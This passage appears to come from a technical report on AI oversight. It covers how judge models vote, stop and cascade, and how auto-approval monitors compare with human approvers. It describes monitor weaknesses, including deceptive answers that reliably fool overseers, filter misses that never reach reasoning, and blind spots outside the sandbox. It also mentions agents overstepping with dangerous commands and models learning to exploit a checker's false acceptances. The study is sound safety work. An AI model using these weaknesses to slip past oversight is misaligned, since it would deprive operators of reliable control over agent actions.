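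On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's, and SCORPIO matched that alternative's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On programming, all the methods reached about the same accuracy.

Part of the gain is lower variance, because each round takes less compute and so allows more scores per answer. But joint scoring also reduced bias compared with scoring answers alone. For example, one competition problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Of the 128 answers, 45 gave the correct 1/576 and 67 gave 576, having assumed without reason that all three numbers exceed 1. A majority vote would have picked 576. When the model scored one of these wrong answers alone, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 runs. When it scored the same answer in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in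 17 of 20 runs. In a group that also contained 1/576, the model had to explain why the answers differed, and it found the unjustified assumption.

Repeating the original question 20 times would never have exposed that error. But larger groups don't always help. Groups of eight increased bias on programming problems, perhaps because the model had too much to compare at once. The other main alternative, a tournament that pairs answers with similar scores, produced more variance than random groups but sometimes less bias.

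Even with the best scoring, accuracy stayed well below coverage, which is the probability that at least one of the candidate answers is correct. A perfect overseer would match coverage by always picking a correct answer when there is one. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage across the two models and three sets of problems. Accuracy also levelled off about 9 points below coverage when a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose among eight of its own attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. The variance again kept falling after the bias had stopped falling.

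### When more votes lower precision

Many overseers accept or reject each item instead of ranking candidates. If such an overseer makes consistent errors, extra votes can reduce its accuracy. Iyengar derives exactly when this happens, using each item's acceptance propensity q, the probability that a single call accepts it. With three independent calls, a majority accepts with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is higher than q if q is above one half and lower if q is below it. As the number of calls grows, the majority ends up accepting every item with q above one half and rejecting every item with q below it.

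Let T_k be the average probability that a majority of k calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the same for a wrong answer. If a share c of the candidates is correct, the precision of acceptance (the share of accepted answers that are correct) is

c·T_k/(c·T_k + (1 − c)·F_k) = 1/(1 + ((1 − c)/c) × (F_k/T_k)).

The number of calls enters only through F_k/T_k. Precision with k calls is therefore lower than with one call exactly when

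F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For a system that draws many candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, this precision is also the highest success rate it can reach.

Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and the overseer accepts each of these with probability 0.9. Of the wrong candidates, 40% are deceptive. The overseer accepts each deceptive candidate with probability 0.6 and each of the other wrong ones with probability 0.1.

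| Calls per candidate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 28% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 28% | 78% |
| 9 | 100% | 29% | 77% |
| 23 | 100% | 33% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 40% | 71% |

Voting over three calls improves precision because the overseer rejects nearly all of the obviously wrong answers and accepts more of the correct ones. After five calls, neither improves much further, but the chance of accepting a deceptive answer keeps rising towards 1. From 23 calls on, precision is slightly lower than with a single call. In the limit, voting multiplies false acceptances by 1.33 and true acceptances by only 1.11. Someone who tested only three and five calls would see the improvement but not the later decline.

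An increase in false acceptances doesn't necessarily lower precision, as Iyengar shows with another example. In it, 40% of candidates are correct, and unlimited votes raise the acceptance of wrong answers from 47% to 60%. If the overseer always accepts nine tenths of the correct answers and never accepts the rest, voting doesn't change how many correct answers it accepts, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. But if it accepts each correct answer with probability 0.6, voting raises their acceptance to 100%, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

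Iyengar then checked the condition on published verdicts from eight language models that had judged another model's answers. Each call went to one of the eight at random, so an answer's propensity was the share of judges that accepted it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, going from one call to nine raised false acceptances by 5% and true acceptances by 3%. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but the average hardly changed, and the share of correct submissions changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls wasted money more than they did harm. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised precision on 86% of the questions. With 64 candidates per question, this added 4.8 points to the share of correct submissions.

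The difference comes from how many wrong answers most of the judges accept. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Different models share these mistakes, so another of them is likely to make the same mistake.

Extra votes can add information even when precision falls. On MATH-500, one call accepts 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. A majority vote of nine calls accepts 95.5% and 53.4%, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The majority rule made the panel more lenient, and requiring more than a majority might have turned the small gain in discrimination into higher precision.

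### How negative drift becomes a shared mistake

The acceptance propensity plays the same role in voting as the drift rate does in the diffusion model. On an item with negative drift, a single verdict is right less than half the time, so extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely, much as longer reasoning does. In the earlier example, a drift of −0.5 gave 31% accuracy after one unit of time. A majority of nine such verdicts would be right 11% of the time, and one chain of reasoning nine times as long would be right 7% of the time.

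According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), majority voting has a ceiling too. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which a single vote is right less than half the time. Correlated errors alone don't create this ceiling. If shared influences make every judge less reliable on some items, but each is right more than half the time on them, the majority still converges on the truth, only more slowly.

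Extended reasoning can change which problems a model answers correctly less than half the time. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right was 37% with thinking off and 14% with it on. But on the problems that stayed hard, the models were more likely to settle on one mistake with thinking on. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 13 points.

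These models were solving problems, whereas an overseer chooses between two verdicts. Any two wrong verdicts on the same item must match, so the rise in matching answers has no direct counterpart in an overseer. The fall in the number of hard problems is more relevant. On some problems, reasoning raised the chance of a correct answer from below one half to above it, which voting can't do.

If a bug fix misleads one overseer because of its reassuring comments, it will probably mislead others too. Researchers measure this overlap with the correlation ρ between judges' errors and convert it into an effective number of independent votes,

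n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

for a panel of k judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The best single judge did about as well as the panel, or better, on all three data sets.

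The errors of more capable judges can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges that had to pick the better of two responses. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, so an 11-member panel that mixed the two was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel. The small models made different mistakes but also many more of them. The effective number of votes measures how much a panel's errors overlap and can't be used as a measure of its accuracy.

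Changing the prompt reduces the overlap in errors less than changing the model does. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so together the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one still did better than any of its members.

### Recognizing the ceiling

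An overseer near its accuracy ceiling gives consistent verdicts when it judges the same item repeatedly, but it still makes errors at a steady rate. A pilot can detect this by running the overseer several times on labelled items, with the largest practical thinking budget. If its verdicts on the items it gets wrong are nearly unanimous, it is near its ceiling.

Without labels, a ceiling on accuracy is easy to miss because agreement looks like certainty. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on practically all of them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for a warning sign that took little compute to check on hard science questions, where voting over many answers often made small models less accurate. Neither agreement among a few answers nor the model's uncertainty over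 its next token showed which questions to leave out of the vote.

Some apparent ceilings are caused by faulty labels. If every judge rejects an item that the answer key lists as correct, the key may be wrong. Kohli's key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items, so some of the 51 unanimous errors may be reasonable readings. But 51% of the wrong labels on these items were "contradiction", compared with only 16.5% of the labels in the answer key, which suggests that the models share a bias. People should read the unanimous errors before trying to remove them.

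### Changes that can raise the ceiling

More reasoning from the same model is the least promising change once its verdicts agree. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took the majority of 16 answers from each of three open models on each of 150 competition problems. They then drew eight more answers and replaced the majority answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. When the extra answers came from the same model, six of the eight rarely agreed on a different answer, and seven never did.

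Letting the model use tools worked better. It wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and its original answer was replaced if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. Running the code may not have caused the improvement, because writing a program also makes the model approach the problem differently.

Checking the actual outcome can avoid the need for the model's judgment. *OpenComputer* (2026) graded agents on tasks in ordinary computer programs. A language model that judged from screenshots and the record of actions matched human judgments on 95 of 120 tasks, while a fixed program that read the exact state of the application matched them on 113. Some failed attempts look right on the screen, and thinking longer about a screenshot can't reveal a setting the screenshot doesn't show.

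Missing information can limit a strong judge as much as a weak one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages and a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When the same judge could see the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

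Kumar and colleagues also tested how well three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, could tell whether claims were true to their sources. The worst judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.775 when given the sources, while the best had only 0.587 without them, where 0.5 is chance. This result partly follows from the task, since a judge can't compare a claim with a text it hasn't seen, but it shows how little a better model makes up for missing sources.

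Extra material helps only when it suits the task. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from providing the article, probably because good summaries of one article can differ. A reference is more useful when there is one right answer. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), a model that predicts whether a partial solution will succeed made smaller errors at every stage of training when its prompt included a reference solution.

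A different model can also help if it is more capable. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge Qwen3.5-4B's answers in place of Qwen3.5-4B itself. After 20 rounds of scoring, the switch raised the share of problems on which the chosen answer was right from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B on programming but misranked different pairs, and the two models disagreed on 13.9% of pairs.

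Such disagreement is a reason to try combining models, but in Ma and Zhang's results no combination clearly beat the more accurate model on its own. This was true even when the more accurate model used only eight answers and the combination used those eight plus 16 from the weaker model. Answers from the more accurate model did correct up to 9 errors per 100 cases in the weaker model's majority votes. Someone who can afford the stronger overseer should first test it alone.

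Training changes the overseer itself. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check mathematical solutions forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, with Python available for calculations. When choosing among 128 answers to each MATH-500 problem, it picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an untrained model of the same size and family. With 32 answers, the lead was smaller (73.8% to 70.0%). The comparison combines training, tools and the two-way check, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

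Consistent errors become more serious when the overseer's verdicts are used to train another model. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained two small models against a checker whose errors the researchers controlled. Random errors and consistent false rejections slowed learning but left final performance about the same. Consistent false acceptances made progress stall or performance collapse, depending on what triggered them. A model in training can learn to produce whatever the checker reliably accepts, so an overseer used for training needs to be tested separately for consistent false acceptances, even if its average error rate is low.

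## Deciding when the overseer should stop thinking

In the diffusion model, an overseer that stops when it has enough evidence needs slightly more than half as much time as one with a fixed time budget to reach the same accuracy. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and whether that amount should change the longer the overseer thinks.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard answer for testing military equipment during the Second World War, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here that an item is bad and that it is good. After each new piece of evidence, the overseer updates the likelihood ratio

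Λ = P(all evidence so far, if bad) / P(all evidence so far, if good).

The overseer flags the item if Λ rises to an upper threshold A, passes it if Λ falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise gathers more evidence.

The thresholds follow from the error rates that the operator will accept. Any run of evidence that ends at A is A times as likely for a bad item as for a good one, so the overseer must flag bad items A times as often as good ones. With a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%, it flags 99% of bad items and 5% of good ones. It passes 1% of bad items and 95% of good ones. Therefore

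A = 0.99/0.05 = 19.8, with logarithm 2.99,

B = 0.01/0.95 = 0.0105, with logarithm −4.55.

Passing an item takes about one and a half times as much evidence as flagging it, because the operator tolerates fewer false acceptances (mistaken passes) than mistaken flags. If the two error rates were swapped, the thresholds would be 4.55 and −2.99.

Suppose the evidence consists of separate quick votes, each of which flags 80% of bad items and 20% of good ones. A vote to flag adds log 4, or 1.39, and a vote to pass subtracts the same amount. The overseer therefore flags an item when the flag votes are three ahead and passes it when the pass votes are four ahead. It needs 5.0 votes on average for a bad item and 6.5 for a good one, while an overseer that always used the same number of votes would need ten to meet both targets. It misses 0.4% of bad items and wrongly flags 1.6% of good ones. Both rates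 are below the targets because the last vote moves the evidence past the threshold, not exactly to it.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates at least as low, whether the item is good or bad. The proof requires independent observations, and repeated calls to one model are not independent because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. It also covers only items that fit one of the two hypotheses. On other items, the overseer can make the most calls and still reach its least reliable verdicts. For example, if a bug is so subtle that half of the calls flag it, the overseer makes 12 calls on average and still passes the bug 43% of the time.

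The likelihood ratio also leaves out how common bad actions are. If one action in 100 is bad, an action that just reaches the flag threshold has only a 17% chance of being bad, and one that just reaches the pass threshold has about a 1 in 9,400 chance.

### Setting thresholds from the cost of time

Wald's test takes the acceptable error rates as given. Psychologists have derived them from the value of time, usually by maximizing the reward rate, which is the number of correct decisions per unit of time. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, proved that one tradeoff between speed and accuracy always maximizes it. For an overseer working through a queue,

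reward rate = accuracy / (average thinking time + overhead),

where the overhead is the time each item takes regardless of deliberation, such as loading the code. Putting the diffusion model's formulas for accuracy and time into this expression gives a condition for the best threshold a:

overhead = (s²/2v²) × (exp(k) − 1 + k), where k = 2va/s².

With the earlier values v = 0.5 and s = 1, and the same drift for every item, the results are as follows.

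| Overhead per item | Best threshold | Accuracy | Average thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 82% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 3.13 | 96% | 5.7 |

Getting the current item right matters more when the next one takes longer to reach. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, found the same effect in a model where evidence arrives as separate observations for or against. When they cut the delay between decisions from 150 observations to 50, the best threshold fell from a lead of five observations to three.

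The optimal performance curve plots the ratio of thinking time to overhead, which depends only on the accuracy reached. It peaks at an accuracy of about 82%, where thinking takes 19% as long as the overhead. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that clear evidence needs little accumulation and that accumulating pure noise doesn't help. The overseer should therefore think longest about items of middling difficulty.

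Maximizing the reward rate therefore means guessing immediately on hopeless items. That is reasonable in an experiment where an error only means a missed reward, but not for an overseer that might let an agent delete a database. The overseer could instead hand the item to a person. Malhotra and colleagues modelled such an option, in which the decision-maker gives up the reward but avoids the larger penalty for an error. They found it worth using only if difficulty varies and its payoff is carefully set.

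Setting the threshold too high is safer than setting it too low. With an overhead of 10, a threshold one unit above the best value lowers the reward rate by about 6%, while one unit below lowers it by about 12%. Karşılar and colleagues report that people set their thresholds too high within a single session. This bias shrinks with practice, and they note that others have explained it as a sensible response to the asymmetry.

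### Lowering the threshold as time passes

When difficulty varies and the overseer can't see it in advance, the same balance of evidence is worth less the longer it took to reach. In the diffusion model with drift variability, if the balance is x after time t, the logarithm of the odds that the favoured verdict is right is

log odds = 2vx/(s² + η²t).

In the earlier example with η = 0.5, a balance of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 if the overseer reaches it almost at once, 2.7 to 1 after 4 units of time and 1.5 to 1 after 16. On nearly half of all items, the odds would eventually settle below 7.4 to 1, so an overseer required to reach those odds before stopping might never stop.

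Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, worked out the best stopping rule for someone who loses a fixed amount of value per unit of time and doesn't know how far apart two options are in value. They should stop when the evidence favours one option by a threshold amount. This threshold should fall towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, so that doubling the time halves it. If the evidence is still nearly balanced after a long time, that suggests the options are nearly equal and further thought has little to gain.

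This result doesn't apply directly to oversight. In the model, a choice is hard when the options are almost equally good, so a mistake does little harm. But in oversight, a subtle security flaw can do as much damage as an obvious one. The model of Malhotra and colleagues is closer to oversight because it gives the same reward for every correct decision, however hard. They computed the best threshold for several mixtures of two difficulty levels in equal parts, with a delay of 150 observations between decisions.

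| Chance that one observation points the right way | Best lead before deciding |
|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 5 throughout |
| 50% on every item (no information) | 0 |
| 70% or 50% | 4 at first, falling to 0 by the 44th observation |
| 70% or 60% | 5 throughout |
| 95% or 60% | 4 at first, rising to 6 |

As the current item becomes more likely to be one of the harder ones, the threshold moves towards the value that suits those items. It falls markedly only when some items are almost or completely hopeless. In the last row it rises, because extra thinking time helps with a 60% item and is hardly needed for a 95% item. Even in that row, the chance of being right at the threshold falls with time.

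People roughly follow this pattern. In *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (2017), Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues ran six experiments in which they could see every piece of evidence a participant received. Participants changed their thresholds in the predicted direction, but often lowered them when a constant threshold would have been best. These deviations tended to reduce their performance only slightly.

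A hard time limit is another reason to lower the threshold as thinking continues. If a missing answer earns nothing, a decision-maker should accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches and guess at the last moment. An overseer that reaches its token limit has a better option than guessing, because the operator can treat a missing verdict as a block or send the item to a person.

### Stopping rules for repeated calls

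A single chain of reasoning doesn't show how the evidence is balanced between possible answers, but repeated calls to a model produce votes that can be counted. Several recent methods use the count to decide when to stop making calls. Their developers tested them on models that answer questions, not on models that judge another model's work.

Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CONSOL*, apply Wald's test to the two most common answers so far, to decide whether the leading answer is really more common than the runner-up. They made the test extremely sensitive by testing an even split against a split of 50.01% to 49.99%, and gave up control of one of the two error rates to save calls. With their settings, Wald's formulas reduce to stopping when the leading answer is three votes ahead. The comparison below is with a majority vote over 40 answers.

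| Test and model | Accuracy with 40 answers | Accuracy with the stopping rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini at low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

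AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain at low effort is three problems. The rule could sample as many as 256 answers to a problem, and Lee, Qi and colleagues think the gain came from sampling more answers to the uncertain ones. The savings are more convincing than the paper's claim to control the rate of false findings, because two equally common answers will eventually end up three votes apart by chance, after an average of nine votes between them.

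A vote count leaves out how confident the model was in each answer. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) weights each answer by a confidence score, usually computed from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. It stops sampling when one answer's share of the total evidence passes a threshold. With only two possible answers, a response with confidence C adds log(C/(1 − C)) to the evidence for its answer, so one verdict at 90% confidence counts for more than five at 60%.

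Across five benchmarks and two 7-billion-parameter models, the best practical version cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 points of majority-vote accuracy. Grade-school problems took 2.4 calls, while the science questions of GPQA took 12.4 and lost 2.1 points of accuracy, because confidence there hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Aghazadeh and colleagues also chose the threshold for each benchmark after seeing which one preserved accuracy, so a new user should expect a somewhat smaller reduction in calls.

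They prove that the method settles on the right answer if confidence-weighted evidence favours it, on average, over every wrong answer. If the evidence on average favours a wrong answer, the right answer's share goes to zero as the number of calls grows, just as negative drift leads an overseer to the wrong verdict.

Stopping early may save money without saving time. A fixed set of sixteen calls can run at once, but with a stopping rule, each call has to finish before the overseer can decide whether to make another. Aghazadeh and colleagues report that stopping early cuts waiting time by 40% to 50%, but they assume that the fixed calls also run one after another.

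Checking the votes after every call and stopping at the first impressive result also raises the risk of error, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the calls as a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money, picks a target answer in advance, and stakes a fraction λ of the money on each bet. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ whenever the model gives the target and by 1 − λ whenever it gives a rival. If the target is no more common than the rival, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee therefore holds no matter when or why the user stops.

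With two possible verdicts and λ = 0.5, eight unanimous calls would be enough for this bet. The full method's test is stricter because it must also rule out common answers that haven't appeared yet. On a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, it certified an answer in at least 98% of cases after about 12 calls on average. A competing method with a fixed number of calls certified only 11%, even with 256 calls or more. Certification means only that the answer is the model's most common one, so if the model is usually wrong about a patient, the method can certify the wrong answer.

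### Adapting the rules to judging

Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence of correctness in judging than in solving. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Three matching answers are about 340 times as likely to be right as wrong. For an overseer that is also right 60% of the time, three matching verdicts are only 3.4 times as likely to be right as wrong, because all its wrong verdicts on an item are the same. A rule of stopping at a three-vote lead that suits mathematics problems could therefore stop an overseer much too early.

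The rules of Lee, Qi and colleagues and of Aghazadeh and colleagues also treat all answers alike, but an overseer usually needs more evidence to pass work than to flag it. An operator can use Wald's formulas to set a separate threshold for each verdict, after measuring on labelled items how often a single call flags bad work and how often it flags good work. The betting method can also handle this asymmetry if the overseer uses it to certify "pass" verdicts and flags everything it fails to certify. The guarantee would then cover "pass", the more dangerous verdict, but it would still concern which verdict the overseer usually gives the item, not whether that verdict is right.

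### Cascades: thinking only about what looks suspicious

Factory inspectors used a simple stopping rule before Wald. They tested a small sample from each batch and took another only if the results were inconclusive. A cascade applies the same idea to oversight by running a quick check on everything and a slower one on whatever the quick check flags.

In an illustrative cascade, a quick filter uses 200 tokens on every action, and a reasoning stage uses another 4,000 on the 8.5% that the filter flags. The average is

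200 + 0.085 × 4,000 = 540 tokens,

about an eighth of the cost of reasoning about every action. Most actions also wait only for the quick filter. For an average of 4,000 tokens, the cascade could spend nearly 45,000 on each flagged action.

The 8.5% is the quick filter's false rejection rate in auto mode. In Anthropic's published figures, adding the reasoning stage cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised false acceptances from 6.6% to 17%, while d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6. The quick filter's threshold is 0.07 below the midpoint between the curves for good and bad actions, which very slightly favours blocking, while the full cascade's threshold is 0.85 above it, which strongly favours passing.

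Since the reasoning stage can only release actions, any mistakes it makes on bad ones add to the filter's misses:

0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.11.

The reasoning stage allowed about 11% of the bad actions that reached it and about 95% of the harmless ones. Even perfect reasoning would not catch the 6.6% of bad actions that the filter misses, because they never reach the reasoning stage.

The remedy is a stricter filter, but it sends more harmless actions to the reasoning stage. If the filter keeps its d′ of 2.9 and nearly all actions are harmless, the costs in the example change as follows.

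| Bad actions the filter misses | Actions it flags | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 8.5% | 540 |
| 2% | 20% | 1,020 |
| 1% | 29% | 1,360 |

Anthropic keeps the computation down by giving both stages the same input apart from the final instruction, so the reasoning stage can reuse nearly all of the processing already done. The overseer did worse on the cases of overstepping when it could also read the agent's messages and the output of the agent's tools.

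With about nine misses in 52 real cases of overstepping, the actual false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which puts d′ between 3.2 and 4.0. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. The improvement in discrimination is more certain because, if the filter's figures are right, false acceptance would have had to reach about 41% for d′ to stay at 2.9. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, false acceptance rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, and d′ rose from about 3.5 to 4.2. The d′ calculations all assume normal curves, which real actions may not follow. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher false acceptance rate than Anthropic had reported.

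In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the overseer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Changes to the prompt have so far done more harm than good. The filter had flagged about six in ten of the bad actions that got through, but the overseer released them after reasoning, so extra thinking sometimes led it to approve actions it should have blocked.

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, uses the sandbox boundary in place of auto mode's quick filter. In a snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 7.2% of actions cross the boundary and reach the overseer, close to the share that auto mode's filter flags. A sandbox rule uses no tokens and gives the same result every time, but the overseer doesn't see harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox, and the published error rates don't cover them.

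Auto-review's approval rate of 99.1% and catch rate of 90.3% give a d′ of about 3.7. Auto mode's is 3.6, but the two figures are hard to compare because one set of bad actions was synthetic and the other real. OpenAI runs Auto-review at low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and working out what the user wanted, so using a better model is one alternative to longer thinking.

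### Comparison with human approvers

These overseers replace a person who clicks "approve", so their error rates should be compared with that person's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct comparison. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring.

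| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%, so adding these testers to auto mode would have gained almost nothing. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

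The study doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, which would make them poor at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, as well as lenient. But they were working in a test environment, and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk.

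Under the reward-rate model, the best policy is close to approving without reading. When Malhotra and colleagues set the prior probability of one answer to 97%, it was best to give that answer before looking at any evidence. But in that model, a missed danger is only as bad as a needless refusal.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

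People look harder at some requests than others, rejecting 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of single permission requests. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false rejections were independent, then at the published rate of 0.4%, three given actions in a row would be blocked by mistake about once in 16 million. The true rate must be higher, because an agent that retries a similar action will often meet the same mistake. Even so, a person who gets a request at that point has much better reason to read it than someone approving the fiftieth routine command.

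## Dividing a fixed budget between generating answers and checking them

An overseer that approves an agent's commands has to judge whatever the agent proposes. When the aim is one correct answer, such as a working bug fix, the overseen model can instead write many candidates for the overseer to choose from, and the two models share a fixed budget. Generating more candidates raises coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, while more checking raises the chance that the overseer picks a correct one. The best split depends on which of the two limits success more, and that changes as the budget grows.

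### A formula for success

Suppose the overseen model writes N independent candidates for a task and the overseer accepts or rejects each one. The system submits an accepted candidate at random, and fails if the overseer accepts none. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ ("tau") the chance that the overseer accepts a correct candidate, and f its false acceptance rate. The chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted is

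a = τp,

and the chance that the overseer accepts a candidate at all is

s = τp + f(1 − p).

The overseer accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Because the candidates are independent, an accepted one is correct with probability a/s, however many others the overseer also accepts. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar uses to plan budgets:

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

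As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s. More candidates can't raise that limit because each one goes through the same imperfect check.

In an invented example, 30% of candidates are correct, and one check accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Generating a candidate uses 1 unit of the budget, and so does each check. The overseer can check each candidate once, or check it three or five times and follow the majority. The number of candidates each budget allows is in brackets.

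| Budget | One check each | Three checks each | Five checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% (4) | 49% (2) | 30% (1) |
| 16 | 77% (8) | 73% (4) | 50% (2) |
| 32 | 79% (16) | 89% (8) | 82% (5) |
| 64 | 79% (32) | 93% (16) | 95% (10) |
| Unlimited | 79% | 94% | 98% |

With 8 units, the number of candidates is the main limit. If the system writes only two, there is a 49% chance that neither is correct, in which case checking can't help. With 32 units, even eight candidates include a correct one 94% of the time. A single check then does worse than three because 21% of the answers it accepts are wrong. One check and three checks are about equally good at 20 units.

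The system can also write candidates one at a time and submit the first one the overseer accepts. The success rate stays the same, because the first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as any other accepted one, but the system uses much less of its budget on average. With a limit of 32 units, it uses an average of about 6 with one check per candidate and about 12 with three.

Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and found smaller savings of 5% to 25%. None of the models solves most of these problems, so the system often uses its whole budget without accepting an answer. Moving the savings to unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 points, which roughly matched the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. Like other stopping rules, this one has the drawback of adding delay.

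### What correlation does to the example

The table assumes that repeated checks of one candidate are independent. At the opposite extreme, every repeat returns the same verdict as the first check. Three checks per candidate would then give 77% at 32 units, slightly less than the 79% from a single check, because the repeats use up budget that could have been used to generate more candidates.

Real overseers fall in between. Suppose 5% of wrong answers fool the overseer every time, and these account for half of its false acceptances. Three checks then give 84% at 32 units, and their ceiling falls from 94% to 88%. If enough wrong answers fool the overseer on most calls, extra votes can lower precision, as explained in an earlier section.

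Candidates are correlated too, because some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH competition set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured solve rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model, Gemma-7B, raised coverage by only 1.6 points because it does poorly on many of the same problems. If the two models' failures were independent, the gain would have been about 5 points.

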